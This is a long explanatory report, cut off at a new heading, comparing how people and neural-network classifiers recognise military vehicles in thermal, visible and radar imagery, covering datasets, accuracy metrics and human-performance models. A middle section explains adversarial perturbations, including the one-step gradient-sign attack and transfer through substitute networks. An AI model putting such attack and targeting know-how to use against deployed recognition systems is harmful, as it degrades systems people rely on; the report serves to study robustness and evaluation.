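# Comparing image classifiers with human recognisers on military targets under adversarial attack

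## Recognising military targets in images, by people and by machines

Automatic target recognition (ATR) is the military name for software that detects or names targets in sensor data. A target is any object that somebody wants to find or name in an image, such as a tank, truck, ship or person. Trained people do the same job by eye. In some systems the software acts alone, as in a missile that picks out its own target at the end of its flight. Engineers call it aided target recognition when the software marks likely targets on a screen and a person decides what they are.

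Software has long been attractive for its speed. Ratches (2011), in *Review of current aided/automatic target acquisition technology for military target acquisition tasks*, rated people well above the algorithms of the time at picking targets out of a scene, but too slow to engage them effectively. People aided by software needed roughly a tenth of the time that people needed alone. Neural networks have since replaced most of the algorithms he described. They perform much better but have one peculiar weakness, which is that an attacker can alter an image too slightly for a person to notice and still make the network name the wrong object. It is hard to establish whether people are more robust on the same images, largely because it is unclear what should count as "the same".

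### One vehicle at three distances

Perić, Livada and colleagues (2019), in *Thermal Imager Range*, measured a border-surveillance camera in the laboratory and calculated the greatest distance at which an observer would succeed half the time. The calculation assumes a vehicle 2.3 metres high and wide, a standard tank size in tests of thermal cameras, and two degrees warmer than its background. The pixel counts below follow from the camera's lens and detector.

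| Task | What the observer can say | Distance | Height of the vehicle in the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Something is there | 13.1 km | about 4 pixels |
| Recognition | It is a tank, not a truck | 6.8 km | about 7 pixels |
| Identification | It is a T-72, not some other tank | 3.6 km | about 14 pixels |

A common rule of thumb is that a target must be 2 pixels across to be detected, 7 to be recognised and 13 to be identified. Weather matters most at long range. When Perić and colleagues added haze to a computer model of a camera, the detection distance dropped from 13.9 to 9.9 km, while the identification distance dropped only from 4.2 to 3.9 km.

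Detection means telling an object of possible military interest from its background, recognition means naming its class, and identification means naming the member of the class. The three terms go back to experiments of the 1950s at the US Army's night-vision laboratory. *Target Acquisition Performance Modeling of Infrared Imaging Systems* (Ratches, Vollmerhausen and Driggers, 2001) describes these experiments, which also led to the army's models of human performance.

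Not everyone keeps to these definitions. The textbook chapter *Definitions and Performance Measures* mentions a US programme in which a person counted as "identified" once the system had established that he was carrying a large weapon and not a farm tool. Radar engineers tend to use "classification" for everything after detection, including determining the exact model of an aircraft. In MSTAR, the best-known public set of military radar images, the task is to distinguish ten vehicle types, including the T-62 and T-72. Most papers call that classification or recognition, but under the definitions above it is largely identification. Before comparing a machine's score with a person's, a reader has to check the list of permitted answers, because the name of the task is a poor guide to its difficulty.

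### Classifiers and detectors

A classifier receives an image of one object, usually cut out of a larger scene and centred, and returns a class. A detector receives the whole scene and must also locate each object, normally by drawing a box around it. A detector can therefore fail in more ways, such as missing a tank, reporting one where there is only a bush, or putting the box in the wrong place.

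Many ATR systems find and identify targets in a chain of stages. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) traces the classical design for radar images to Lincoln Laboratory in 1993. In that design, a fast first stage discards empty background, a second rejects natural clutter that resembles a target, and a third identifies what is left. Engineers can test the stages separately or the whole chain together, and the two approaches can give very different results.

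In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, Shaya (2026) trained a modern classifier on MSTAR, where every vehicle sits in the middle of its image. The classifier labelled 99.1% of the test images correctly. In *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition*, Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues (2026) tested eight families of detectors on 3,316 video frames from France and Norway that showed people, civilian vehicles and armour such as the T-72. None of the detectors had trained on military images. The best reached an average precision of 29.3%, even though it only had to label each object "person" or "vehicle". On small objects filmed from the air, no detector exceeded 10% on a stricter version of the measure.

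The two results are on different scales. Average precision reflects both missed targets and false alarms, and a detection counts as correct only when its box overlaps sufficiently with the one a human annotator drew. Some scores were low because the annotators had included the gun barrel in their boxes, while the detector's boxes stopped at the hull. Liezenga and colleagues doubt that this matters much to somebody who needs to know that a tank is there. Still, the gap between the two results is a reason not to treat a classifier's score as a forecast of how a complete system would perform in the field.

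### What the sensors record

A visible-light image records reflected light, which by day comes almost entirely from the sun. Perić and colleagues put sunlight at about 750 watts per square metre in the visible band, where an object at 27 °C emits almost nothing. A tank is therefore visible by its paint, its lit and shaded faces, and its shadow. Camouflage paint works in such images by breaking up the vehicle's outline. From above, a dark vehicle can also merge with its own shadow.

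A thermal image records the infrared radiation that warm objects emit. In visible light the sun outweighs the object as a source, but in the long-wave band the object contributes 130 watts per square metre and the sun only 1.5. In the mid-wave band sunlight still outweighs emission, so a daytime image can mix heat with reflected sunlight. A tank appears in a thermal image as a pattern of temperatures. The engine and exhaust may glow while much of the hull blends into the ground. The pattern changes when the tank has been driving, firing or standing in the rain. It also depends on the surface material. In a long-wave image, a one per cent difference in emissivity, which is how readily a surface radiates, looks like a temperature difference of 0.9 degrees.

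Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) sends out its own pulses and records the echoes, so it works at night, and its wavelengths of centimetres or more pass through cloud. Resolving fine detail would ordinarily require a very long antenna. NASA's *What is Synthetic Aperture Radar?* gives the example of a satellite with a 5 cm wavelength, which would need an antenna 4,250 metres long to resolve 10 metres on the ground. SAR avoids this need by combining echoes that a short antenna collects as it moves along its path.

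People have to learn to read the resulting image. Smooth surfaces reflect the pulse away and appear black, metal corners send it back and appear bright, and the ground behind a tall object lies in radar shadow, as Alaska Satellite Facility's *How do I interpret SAR images?* explains. A tank therefore appears as a cluster of bright points beside a dark patch. The whole image is also covered in speckle, a grain that arises because each pixel adds up the echoes of many small reflectors. Zhou and colleagues point out that a fairly small change in the radar's viewing angle can change which parts of the target return the strongest echo, so the same tank can look different from one image to the next.

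### The people who do this work

The human recognisers include gunners looking through a vehicle's sight, drone operators watching video, and imagery analysts. They differ in their available time, screens and training, and training seems to matter a good deal. Dyer and O'Kane, in *CVIPLUS*, write that the US Army had lacked proper teaching material for thermal sights since it fielded them on anti-armour weapons in the 1970s. They attribute the night-time friendly-fire incidents of the 1991 Gulf War partly to that gap. In an experiment with 109 soldiers at Fort Hood, Texas, O'Kane and O'Connor found that software that taught the shapes and positions of hot spots, mainly engines and exhausts, significantly improved vehicle recognition.

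Misidentifying vehicles has become a problem again with small drones. Melfi and David, writing in a US Army field artillery bulletin, report that soldiers in Europe often label Soviet-era vehicles as enemy although allies drive them too, and that most drone operators have not been trained to recognise vehicles from a drone's view. A soldier who correctly identifies an allied tank as a T-72 may still take it for an enemy and fire on it, a mistake that identification scores do not measure.

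Analysts also supply many of the labels that testers use to score the machines. Test-range records show which vehicle stood where, but someone has to decide which pixels belong to it, so *Definitions and Performance Measures* describes "image truth" as expert opinion. The vehicle type is hardly in doubt in a staged collection like MSTAR, but the "correct" label for a vehicle that happened to drive through the scene may be one analyst's best guess.

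### From pixels to class scores

An image reaches a neural network as a grid of numbers, one or more per pixel. Each layer of the network multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds them up and passes the sums through a simple bend, for instance by setting negative sums to zero. After many layers the network produces one raw score per class. A final formula turns the raw scores *z* into shares that add up to 1:

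*p*(class *k*) = exp(*z*ₖ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ)

Raw scores of 3 for tank, 2 for armoured personnel carrier and 1 for truck become shares of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and the classifier outputs "tank". The shares look like probabilities but should be treated with some caution, because they add up to 1 whatever the image contains. A network with only these three classes will divide that total among them even when the image shows a barn.

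Developers set the weights by training the classifier on thousands of labelled images. For each image they compute a loss, commonly −log *p* for the correct class, which is large when that class gets a small share. They then adjust every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the loss, and repeat. The resulting score can depend on any pattern of pixels that separates the classes, whether or not the pattern is part of the vehicle.

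Shaya tested how well a network could classify MSTAR vehicles from the background alone by blanking out the middle of every image, in training and in testing, leaving only a 16-pixel frame of ground. The network still identified 73.3% of the missing vehicles correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. With the vehicle alone, it reached 98.5%. Since a network can score well from the vehicle and fairly well from the background, a score of 99% does not show which cues it used. A person who recognises a tank by its turret and a network that relies partly on the grass can be equally accurate but fail under quite different changes to the image.

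### A small change that alters the answer

Training adjusts a classifier's weights while keeping the images fixed. To create an adversarial perturbation, an attacker uses the same calculation but keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the pixels in whatever direction makes the classifier err.

A toy calculation shows why tiny adjustments can be enough. In the example above, the tank led the personnel carrier by 1 in raw score. Suppose this lead is a weighted sum of the 16,384 pixels in a 128 by 128 image. Each pixel runs from 0 (black) to 1 (white) in steps of 1/255, and every weight is either +0.02 or −0.02. The attacker moves each pixel by one step, darker where the weight is positive and lighter where it is negative (leaving aside pixels that are already fully black or white). Changing one pixel reduces the lead by less than 0.0001, but changing all of them reduces it by about 1.3, which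 puts the carrier ahead and changes the answer. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out and shift the lead by about 0.01. An observer would be unlikely to notice either set of changes.

Real networks are not plain weighted sums, and it was a surprise that they failed in this way. In *Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks* (2013), Christian Szegedy and colleagues searched for the smallest change that would make an image classifier err, and found changes that people could hardly see. The altered images often fooled other networks too, including some trained on different pictures. This matters for military use because an attacker will seldom have the opponent's software and may have to compute the change on a substitute.

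A year later Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Szegedy argued, in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, that networks behave enough like weighted sums for the toy case to carry over. Their attack takes one step:

*x*′ = *x* + ε · sign(∇ₓ *J*)

Here *x* is the image, *J* is the loss, and ∇ₓ *J* gives the direction in which changing each pixel would raise the loss. The perturbation budget, ε, is the most that any pixel may change. In their best-known example, a network labelled a photograph "panda" with 57.7% confidence and the altered copy "gibbon" with 99.3%. Projected gradient descent, now the usual test, takes many smaller steps under the same kind of limit. The early experiments used everyday photographs and handwritten digits, but Zhou and colleagues also list sensitivity to adversarial perturbations among the open problems of radar classifiers.

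### What has to be equal

The question is how far each recogniser's accuracy falls when an adversary alters the input, given the same task and the same images, and what must be held equal for the two falls to be comparable. The fall is the accuracy on the original images minus the accuracy on the altered ones. Any report of the result should include both accuracies, because a machine that drops from 99% to 60% has the same final accuracy as a person who drops from 62% to 60%, but has fallen much further.

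It can be difficult to give people and machines equivalent images. *Definitions and Performance Measures* notes that a machine may receive 14-bit images at 120 frames a second while the operator watches 8-bit video at 30. One brightness step on the operator's screen then spans 64 steps in the machine's data, so a small enough perturbation could be lost before the image is displayed, and the display would explain why the operator was unaffected. Radar images present a similar problem, because software can use the full complex-valued signal while people see only its strength.

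For a fair comparison, people and software also need the same prior knowledge, because a recogniser that has been told which vehicles to expect, and in what proportions, has an advantage over one that has not. Tests with people must specify the viewing time and the screen. People also tire, and they learn the peculiarities of a set of images as the test goes on, whereas software normally does not unless programmed to.

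An attacker can compute a perturbation from a network's weights but cannot do the same for a human gunner, so the person faces an attack designed for the machine. A small fall in human accuracy therefore shows that people withstand perturbations aimed at machines, not that they are hard to fool in general. Also, if the attacker changes an image labelled "tank" so much that competent observers see a truck, "truck" is no longer a mistake for the person, and arguably not for the machine either.

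## Measuring a classifier's accuracy across sensors and conditions

Accuracy is the share of test images that a classifier names correctly. Researchers call accuracy on unattacked images clean accuracy, and they measure any drop under attack from that baseline. Readers need the counts behind the percentage to tell which vehicles the classifier confuses, or how it would perform where tanks are rare.

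### Reading a confusion matrix

A confusion matrix is a table that counts a classifier's answers, with one row for each true class and one column for each possible answer. Correct answers lie on the diagonal, and every other cell counts one kind of mistake. *Classifying Objects in LWIR Imagery via CNNs* (Rodger, Connor and Robertson, 2016) includes complete matrices for a network that sorted long-wave thermal images into six classes: person, land vehicle, helicopter, aeroplane, drone and "false alarm". The network labelled 977 of 1,000 test images correctly, an accuracy of 97.7%.

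Recall is the share of a class's true members that the classifier finds, calculated along a row of the confusion matrix. The test contained 309 land vehicles and the network recognised 301 of them, a recall of 97.4%. Precision is the share of the classifier's labels for a class that are correct, calculated down a column. The network labelled 306 targets "land vehicle" and 301 of those labels were correct, a precision of 98.4%.

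Rodger and colleagues then added a seventh class for targets too distant to identify. On a test set of the same size, accuracy fell by only two points, to 95.7%, but recall for drones fell from 95% to 82%, mainly because the network classified 10 of 65 drones as false alarms. The network labelled all 180 distant targets correctly, and without them overall accuracy would have been 94.8%.

### Rare targets and false alarms

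Suppose 10,000 vehicles pass a sensor and 100 of them are tanks. A classifier recognises 95% of the tanks and mistakes 2% of the other vehicles for tanks.

| | Called "tank" | Called something else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tanks | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Other vehicles | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |

The classifier labels 293 images as tanks, and 95 of those labels are correct, so its precision is about 32%, although its recall is high and its accuracy is 98%. A classifier that never labelled an image as a tank would have an accuracy of 99%.

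The cause is the base rate, the share of tanks in the traffic. If *r* is the recall, *f* the share of other vehicles that the classifier calls tanks, and *b* the base rate, then

precision = *rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*))

With equal numbers of tanks and other vehicles, the same classifier would have a precision of 98%. Many test sets contain roughly as many images of one class as of another, so the precision measured on them is a poor estimate of precision on a road where one vehicle in a hundred is a tank. Recall and *f* change less between the test set and the road, as long as the images are similar, so a reader can use them to calculate precision at a more realistic base rate. For 90% precision on that road with the same recall, *f* would have to fall from 2% to about 0.1%.

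Ratches writes that target-recognition software can raise so many false alarms in ground combat that the operator turns it off. False alarms can also be dangerous, since a crew that fires at a bush gives away its position.

### Thresholds and curves

A classifier raises an alarm when its score for "tank" reaches a chosen threshold. With a lower threshold, it finds more tanks but also raises more false alarms. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots recall against the false alarm rate at every threshold. Ratches describes how the US Army's night-vision laboratory draws one for a detector. The testers rank the detector's marks by confidence, then work down from the highest, checking each mark against the recorded positions of the real targets and adding a point to the curve.

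An ROC curve does not depend on the base rate, which makes it convenient for comparing two classifiers but a poor guide to what an operator will experience. False alarm rates of 2% and 0.1% are hard to tell apart on the plot because both sit at its extreme left edge, but in the example above they give precisions of 32% and 90%.

"False alarm rate" also has two meanings. For a classifier, it is the share of non-targets mistaken for targets, which is *f* in the formula. For a detector, military testers can't count the non-targets, because any patch of ground might be one, so they count false alarms per square degree of view for ground sensors and per square kilometre for airborne ones. A drone whose software raises one false alarm per ten square kilometres will raise 50 in a search of 500 square kilometres.

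Detector researchers mostly report average precision instead. Suppose a test contains three tanks, and the detector marks a tank, a bush and another tank, in descending order of confidence. Precision is 1/1 when it finds the first tank and 2/3 when it finds the second. The third tank, which it never finds, counts as zero. Average precision is the mean of these three values, 0.56. Published versions smooth the precision-recall curve slightly. Mean average precision, or mAP, is the mean of average precision over the classes.

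The area shared by the detector's box and the annotator's must usually be at least half of the area they cover together. A stricter version averages the results over overlap requirements from 50% to 95%. A low average precision does not show whether the detector missed tanks, raised false alarms or drew inaccurate boxes, and it does not correspond to any single threshold an operator could set.

### One score for each condition

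An operating condition is anything about the target, the sensor or the surroundings that changes the image, such as range, viewing angle, weather or the variant of the vehicle. If a classifier is right 95% of the time in open country and 50% of the time among trees, it will score 90.5% on a test with nine open scenes for every wooded one, but an army fighting in a forest will get 50% accuracy. The overall score depends mostly on the mix of images the tester chose, so testers should report accuracy for each condition separately.

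Ratches writes that a ROC curve holds only for one combination of algorithm, scene, training images and test images. Testers can't sample every condition, so they have to choose some, and Ratches reports that government evaluators and industrial developers usually disagree about which ones. Artificial images have not resolved this disagreement. When army researchers tested an algorithm on computer-generated scenes, it detected targets about as often as in real ones, but its false alarm rate was very different, probably because the artificial backgrounds did not contain the same confusing objects.

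Splitting the results by condition leaves fewer images for each score, which makes each score less certain. It is still better to know that a score for tanks in snow is based on 20 images than to average those 20 with the rest.

### Vehicles outside the list

Most accuracy figures come from tests that contain only vehicles on the classifier's target list, so they do not show what the classifier does with an unlisted vehicle such as a combine harvester. Testers can fix this by including unlisted vehicles and giving each type its own row in the confusion matrix. Any harvester labelled as a target is an error, and the harvester row shows which targets the classifier mistakes harvesters for.

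The classifier also needs a way to decline to classify an image. Developers can have it output "unknown" when its highest score is too low, or they can train a separate class for everything else, as Rodger and colleagues did with their "false alarm" class. That class contained images of things that commonly set off thermal detectors, including cloud edges, bushes, branches and the corners of buildings. In the six-class test, the network rejected 238 of 246 such images and classified the other eight as people, vehicles, aeroplanes or drones. It also rejected five of the 754 real objects.

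Both kinds of error belong in the report, measured at the same threshold, because a developer can always reduce one by accepting more of the other. A good result on bushes may not extend to unfamiliar vehicles. The network was trained on the same sorts of clutter that appeared in the test, but Rodger and colleagues acknowledge that the class in principle covers anything outside the five real classes. A harder test would exclude some types of unlisted vehicle from the training images.

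### Radar: MSTAR

Most claims about the accuracy of radar classifiers rest on the MSTAR (Moving and Stationary Target Acquisition and Recognition) dataset. *Towards a Large Language-Vision Question Answering Model for MSTAR Automatic Target Recognition* (Ramirez, Overman and colleagues, 2026) traces the dataset to flights in 1995 and 1996 over two bases, Redstone Arsenal in Alabama and Eglin in Florida. The Air Force Research Laboratory, the defence research agency DARPA and Sandia National Laboratories produced the images. The usual ten classes are two tanks, four armoured personnel carriers and scout cars, a self-propelled howitzer, an anti-aircraft gun, a truck and a bulldozer. Each image is 128 pixels square and has a resolution of about 30 centimetres. The radar imaged each vehicle from all sides at intervals of about one degree.

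The standard operating conditions are easy for a classifier. The training images come from a radar pointed 17 degrees below the horizontal, and the test images from one at 15 degrees. According to the serial numbers listed in a survey by Kechagias-Stamatis (2020), eight of the ten target types are represented by a single vehicle. For those types, the test images show the same vehicle as the training images, from an angle two degrees lower.

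The extended operating conditions are meant to be harder. Testers use steeper angles of 30 and 45 degrees, other variants of the same vehicle, turned turrets or partly hidden targets, and some add artificial noise or lower the resolution. Results are difficult to compare because researchers keep creating their own versions of the tests. Kechagias-Stamatis counted more than 17 versions of the standard test and more than 33 of the extended one. He also objects that everyone has the test images in advance, so nobody knows how the methods would perform on images their developers had never seen.

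A score near 99% under standard conditions therefore shows that a network can separate ten familiar vehicles on familiar ground. Milligan (2026), in *On the Utility and Limitations of the MSTAR Dataset*, recommends MSTAR for developing and debugging classifiers but advises against using it to judge whether they are ready for the field. His network reached 93% accuracy on MSTAR, a figure that does not reveal how often it mistook other objects for bulldozers. It found every bulldozer, but 28% of the objects it labelled as bulldozers were something else.

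Accuracy was 41% on ATRNet-STAR, a newer set in which targets sit off-centre and at more varied angles. Lower accuracy on this set is plausible, but the size of the drop deserves little trust. Milligan describes the paper as work in progress and says that he tested the same trained network on both sets. However, his results list seven classes for MSTAR and ten for ATRNet-STAR, and a network cannot predict classes it was not trained on.

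### Target, shadow or ground

In *Explainability of Deep SAR ATR Through Feature Analysis*, Belloni, Aouf and colleagues asked whether a network relies on the target, its radar shadow or the ground around it. They trained a network on ordinary MSTAR images, then blacked out parts of the test images.

| Parts left visible | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Target, shadow and ground | 98% |
| Target and ground | 65% |
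| Target, with or without its shadow | 33–34% |
| Shadow and ground | 27% |
| Ground only | 23% |
| Shadow only | 16% |

Guessing would be correct 10% of the time. The shadow seems to matter least on average, although the network still recognised 80% of the bulldozers from their shadows alone. When only the ground was visible, the network still classified 97% of the ZIL-131 trucks and 70% of the BTR-70 carriers correctly, but none of the T-72s.

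Belloni and colleagues suggest that their network may default to "ZIL" when its confidence is low, in which case the 97% recall would come with low precision. The low score for the target alone is also misleading, because the network had not been trained on vehicles surrounded by black, and part of its failure is probably due to the unfamiliar kind of image. Belloni and colleagues propose filling the hidden areas with realistic ground texture in future. Shaya's network had also trained on masked images, and it reached 98.5% from the vehicle alone. Shaya therefore measured how much information each part of the image contains, while Belloni and colleagues measured how well a network trained on whole images performs when a part is hidden.

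Both experiments indicate that the ground in MSTAR images helps identify the vehicle. For some vehicle types, the training and test images have matching backgrounds, so a network can learn to recognise the background instead of the vehicle. But some of the useful information outside the vehicle's outline does come from the vehicle, because radar echoes that bounce between it and the ground can land there and carry information about its shape.

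Training can affect how much a network relies on the background. Belloni and colleagues also trained a network without the usual randomly shifted copies of the images. It scored 95.5%, against 98.2% for the network trained with them, and appeared to rely more on the background for several vehicles. When they slid a small black square across the images, the more accurate network was most sensitive to the turret area of most tanks and carriers, where a human analyst might also look. The two networks had thus learned noticeably different things, although their accuracy differed by less than three points. This difference could also matter under attack, since an attacker could tamper with the ground around a truck if the network uses it to recognise the truck.

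### Thermal: accuracy by range

Thermal images of military vehicles are usually secret. Ratches complains that university researchers had to develop their algorithms on images of civilian cars on American highways. The US Army's night-vision laboratory eased the problem by releasing the ATR Algorithm Development Image Database, which contains over 300 gigabytes of mid-wave thermal and visible video. The footage shows ten military and civilian vehicles, and people on foot, in a desert. Each vehicle drove in circles at 10 miles an hour while cameras filmed it for a minute at a time, by day and by night, at distances from 1 to 5 kilometres in steps of 500 metres.

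That design lets researchers test a recogniser at a range it was not trained on. In *YOLOatr*, Safdar, Akram and colleagues (2025) did this with a modified version of YOLOv5, a popular detector. They trained it on four vehicles (a T-72, a light armoured vehicle, a pickup and an SUV) at 1 to 2.5 kilometres.

| Detector | Test at 1–2.5 km (mAP) | Test at 3 km (mAP) |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5, unmodified | 99.4% | 26.3% |
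| YOLOatr | 99.6% | 37.7% |

The modifications made almost no difference at the familiar ranges but helped at 3 kilometres, although the abstract gives only the 99.6% figure. The fall also varied by vehicle, with YOLOatr's average precision at 3 kilometres being 62% for the T-72, 39% for the SUV and 16% for the pickup. Safdar and colleagues think the tank's greater size and heat may have helped.

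A vehicle's image shrinks by only a sixth between 2.5 and 3 kilometres, which seems too little to explain the loss of 60 points. The study cites the smaller target, the loss of detail and the change of background. The choice of test frames probably contributed too. The database has one video for each combination of vehicle, range and time of day, so at the ranges used in training, the training and test frames came from the same videos. At 10 miles an hour a vehicle moves 15 centimetres from one frame to the next, so many test frames must have been nearly identical to frames in the training set.

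Chen and Wang (2020), in *Target Recognition in Infrared Circumferential Scanning System via Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, warn against splitting a single thermal sequence at random into training and test sets. The two sets differ too little for a high test score to show how well the classifier would do on other scenes. To get more variety, they cut targets out of existing thermal footage and pasted them into seven kinds of background at four sizes. The resulting images have the same problem as other artificial scenes, but their backgrounds do vary.

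Arif and Mahalanobis (2020), in *Multiple View Generation and Classification of Mid-Wave Infrared Images Using Deep Learning*, reported a lower score from an experiment with fewer near-duplicates. They used cropped images from the Army database, taken at a kilometre or less, with about 180 views per vehicle spaced five degrees apart. Their classifier distinguished eight vehicles with 79% accuracy. When they replaced all the training images of one vehicle, the BRDM-2 scout car, with views generated by another network, accuracy dropped to 68%. The 99.6% comes from a different task and a different measure, but its distance from the 79% illustrates how much a score on the same database depends on the choice of frames and classes.

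Safdar and colleagues had more success at long range when YOLOatr only had to detect a vehicle without identifying its type. After training on data from 4 and 4.5 kilometres, it reached 73% at 5 kilometres. An older detector had reached less than 4% in an earlier study.

### Visible light: from the ground and from the air

The European STORE project (Shared daTabase for Optronics image Recognition and Evaluation) has built a set of military images that only its consortium can obtain. This is an advantage for testing, because no public model can have trained on them. Liezenga and colleagues took their test frames from 80 of the project's videos, with 10,683 people and vehicles in all. The best average precision was just under 30%.

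They also tried to improve the detectors by training them further, or fine-tuning them, on VisDrone, a public collection of drone pictures of Chinese cities and suburbs. This improved results on views from the air but worsened them on views from the ground in every family they tested. The table gives average precision for three of the detectors.

| Detector | Air, before | Air, after | Ground, before | Ground, after |
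|---|---|---|---|---|
| RT-DETR (medium size) | 17.5% | 27.1% | 26.9% | 18.9% |
| YOLO-World | 15.8% | 19.2% | 28.3% | 14.6% |
| YOLO11 | 13.3% | 18.8% | 26.7% | 10.6% |

Fine-tuning looks like a mistake on the combined score because four fifths of the frames were views from the ground, but it would be the right choice for a drone operator. RT-DETR's combined score barely changed, from 27.1% to 26.7%, even though its results for the two viewpoints nearly swapped.

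Detectors with no special training did worse on STORE's air views than on its ground views, but the frames cannot show whether viewpoint was the cause. All the air views come from Fontevraud in France and all the ground views from near Kongsberg in Norway, so landscape and weather differ too. Size explains at least part of the gap, because objects filmed from the air were smaller. On the stricter measure, the larger version of RT-DETR scored 55% on objects bigger than 96 by 96 pixels, 25% on medium-sized ones and 8% on those smaller than 32 by 32. Ratches had reported that the air view was easier for older algorithms, because clutter is less confusing from above and an aircraft's altitude is known, which helps in estimating how large a target should appear.

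The study tests detection with only two classes, so a detector that labels both a T-72 and a delivery van "vehicle" is scored as correct. The figures therefore don't measure whether the detector could distinguish a tank from a truck, which is a large part of what human gunners and analysts do. Liezenga and colleagues conclude that detectors for military use still need training on military images.

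### Vision-language models

A vision-language model learns from pictures together with text, often gathered from the internet. It can attempt a task "zero-shot", meaning without training on labelled examples of that task. CLIP, a well-known kind, turns an image and a set of written labels into lists of numbers and picks the label whose numbers are closest to the image's. Other vision-language models write their answers in sentences.

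Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, tested a recent CLIP model on 289 vehicles cropped from three public videos of the war in Ukraine. The model had to classify the vehicles by function, such as armoured personnel carrier, military truck or self-propelled artillery. Its accuracy was 81% on one video, 88% on another and only 45% on the third, a
result they attributed to the quality of the footage. The two better results are impressive for a model with no special training, though the videos were public and may have been in its training data. The variation between videos is as informative as the overall accuracy, because an average would have hidden that the model misclassified more than half of the vehicles in one video.

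Overhead images seem harder. In *RRS-10K*, Lai, Qi and colleagues (2026) collected 10,738 visible-light satellite and aerial images of military scenes from 24 countries and wrote questions about them, most of them multiple-choice. They tested 52 models, including 43 vision-language models, and rated the zero-shot results as "only moderate". The models had particular trouble with locating objects and with questions that needed several steps of reasoning. General models often confused airports, training grounds and launch sites. The manuscript dates from May 2026, so it does not cover later models.

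*FM4SAR-Bench 1.0* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared the published results of 115 models, including 40 vision-language models. Those built specifically for radar did not significantly outperform those trained on a mixture of satellite images that included some radar. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the shortage of public, labelled radar images. They did not rerun the models on a common test, so the comparison also reflects differences between the original experiments.

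Ramirez and colleagues fine-tuned LLaVA-NeXT, a model with about seven billion parameters, on 3,112 MSTAR images of eleven target types. It then did about as well as ordinary classifiers. Its best version labelled 98.2% of the test images correctly, but they chose that version by its score on the same images. The average over the later stages of training was 95.8%. Most of the errors involved the BMP-2 and the BTR-70. The images of both came from the Redstone flights, and these were the only two vehicles whose image files the team had produced themselves with a conversion program. Ramirez and colleagues suspect that the model had picked up traces of the file compression or of the site.

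The model also sometimes named vehicles that do not exist, such as "D-72" and "DMP-28". An ordinary classifier cannot make this mistake, but this model can because it spells out its answers piece by piece. Ramirez and colleagues had to add an "unknown" column to their confusion matrix for these answers. In another experiment, they trained the model to answer with short descriptions, for example that the T-72 is a tracked medium tank, and then asked it whether the vehicle in an image had wheels or tracks. It nearly always repeated one of the descriptions it had learned instead of answering the question.

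## Measuring how well people recognise targets

A trained classifier normally gives the same answer each time it receives the same image, but two soldiers may disagree about an image, and either may answer differently a week later. A figure for human accuracy is therefore an average over the people who happened to take the test. Engineers have tried to predict that average since the 1950s, mainly to compare sights and cameras before they are built.

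### The Johnson criteria

In 1958 John Johnson of the US Army's night-vision laboratory related the chance of recognising a target to the amount of detail an observer can see across it. He measured detail in cycles, where one cycle is a dark bar next to a light bar. The number of cycles resolved on a tank is the number that fit across a striped panel of the same height and contrast against the background, when the stripes are so fine that the observer can only just tell them apart. *History and Evolution of the Johnson Criteria* (Sjaardema, Smith and Birch, 2015) lists how many cycles observers needed to succeed half the time.

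| Task | Cycles across the target |
|---|---|
| Detection | 1.0 ± 0.25 |
| Orientation (which way it faces) | 1.4 ± 0.35 |
| Recognition | 4.0 ± 0.8 |
| Identification | 6.4 ± 1.5 |

A cycle takes at least two pixels to display, so these figures are close to the rule of thumb of 2, 7 and 13 pixels.

The criteria turn easily into a distance. A target *D* metres high at *R* kilometres spans *D*/*R* milliradians, and a camera that resolves *f* cycles per milliradian puts *fD*/*R* cycles on it. Setting that equal to 4 gives the distance at which half the attempts at recognition succeed:

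*R*₅₀ = *fD* / 4

With a camera that resolves 2.8 cycles per milliradian, a vehicle 2.45 metres high has a recognition distance of about 1.7 kilometres.

Johnson knew that his numbers would change with the viewing angle and the camera. According to Sjaardema and colleagues, nobody at first expected this rough guide to be used outside his branch of the laboratory, but the need for such a rule was so great that it spread and became the basis of many models for the next 50 years.

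### The targeting task performance metric

Johnson's count depends only on the finest detail that an observer can just make out. Two images with the same finest detail get the same count, even if the hull and turret stand out strongly in one and barely show in the other. The army's replacement, the targeting task performance (TTP) metric, also gives credit for contrast in the coarser shapes. Zhang, Martino and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing Human Performance on Target Localization in Near Infrared and Long Wave*, write it as

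TTP = ∫ √( *C* / CTF(ξ) ) dξ

Here *C* is the target's contrast with its background and ξ is the fineness of the detail, in cycles per milliradian. CTF(ξ) is the lowest contrast at which an average observer, using this camera and screen, can see detail that fine. The integral runs over every ξ at which the target's contrast exceeds that threshold. The number of resolved cycles on the target is then

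*V* = (*s* / *R*) × TTP

where *s* is the target's size (the square root of its visible area) and *R* its distance. Since *V* is a weighted sum and not a count of bars, its values can't be compared with Johnson's.

The difficulty of a task is expressed by *V*₅₀, the value of *V* at which observers succeed half the time. Experimenters find it by fitting a curve to observers' answers. With *r* = *V*/*V*₅₀, the probability of success is

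*P* = *r*^(*A* + *Br*) / (1 + *r*^(*A* + *Br*)), with *A* = 1.51 and *B* = 0.24

| *r* | Exponent | *r* to that power | *P* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.99 | 3.97 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 1.75 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 1.63 | 0.32 | 0.24 |

If contrast stays the same, doubling the distance halves *V*. Observers who succeed half the time at 2 kilometres should therefore succeed about 80% of the time at 1 kilometre and 24% of the time at 4. In haze the decline is steeper, because contrast also drops with distance. An equation from 1974 for Johnson's cycles has the same form but an exponent of 2.7 + 0.7*r*, which would give 94% and 11% at those two distances. On the newer curve, recognition declines gradually with distance. A camera's quoted "recognition range" is usually the distance at which half the answers are wrong, so on that curve getting 80% right means halving the distance.

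### Running an observer experiment

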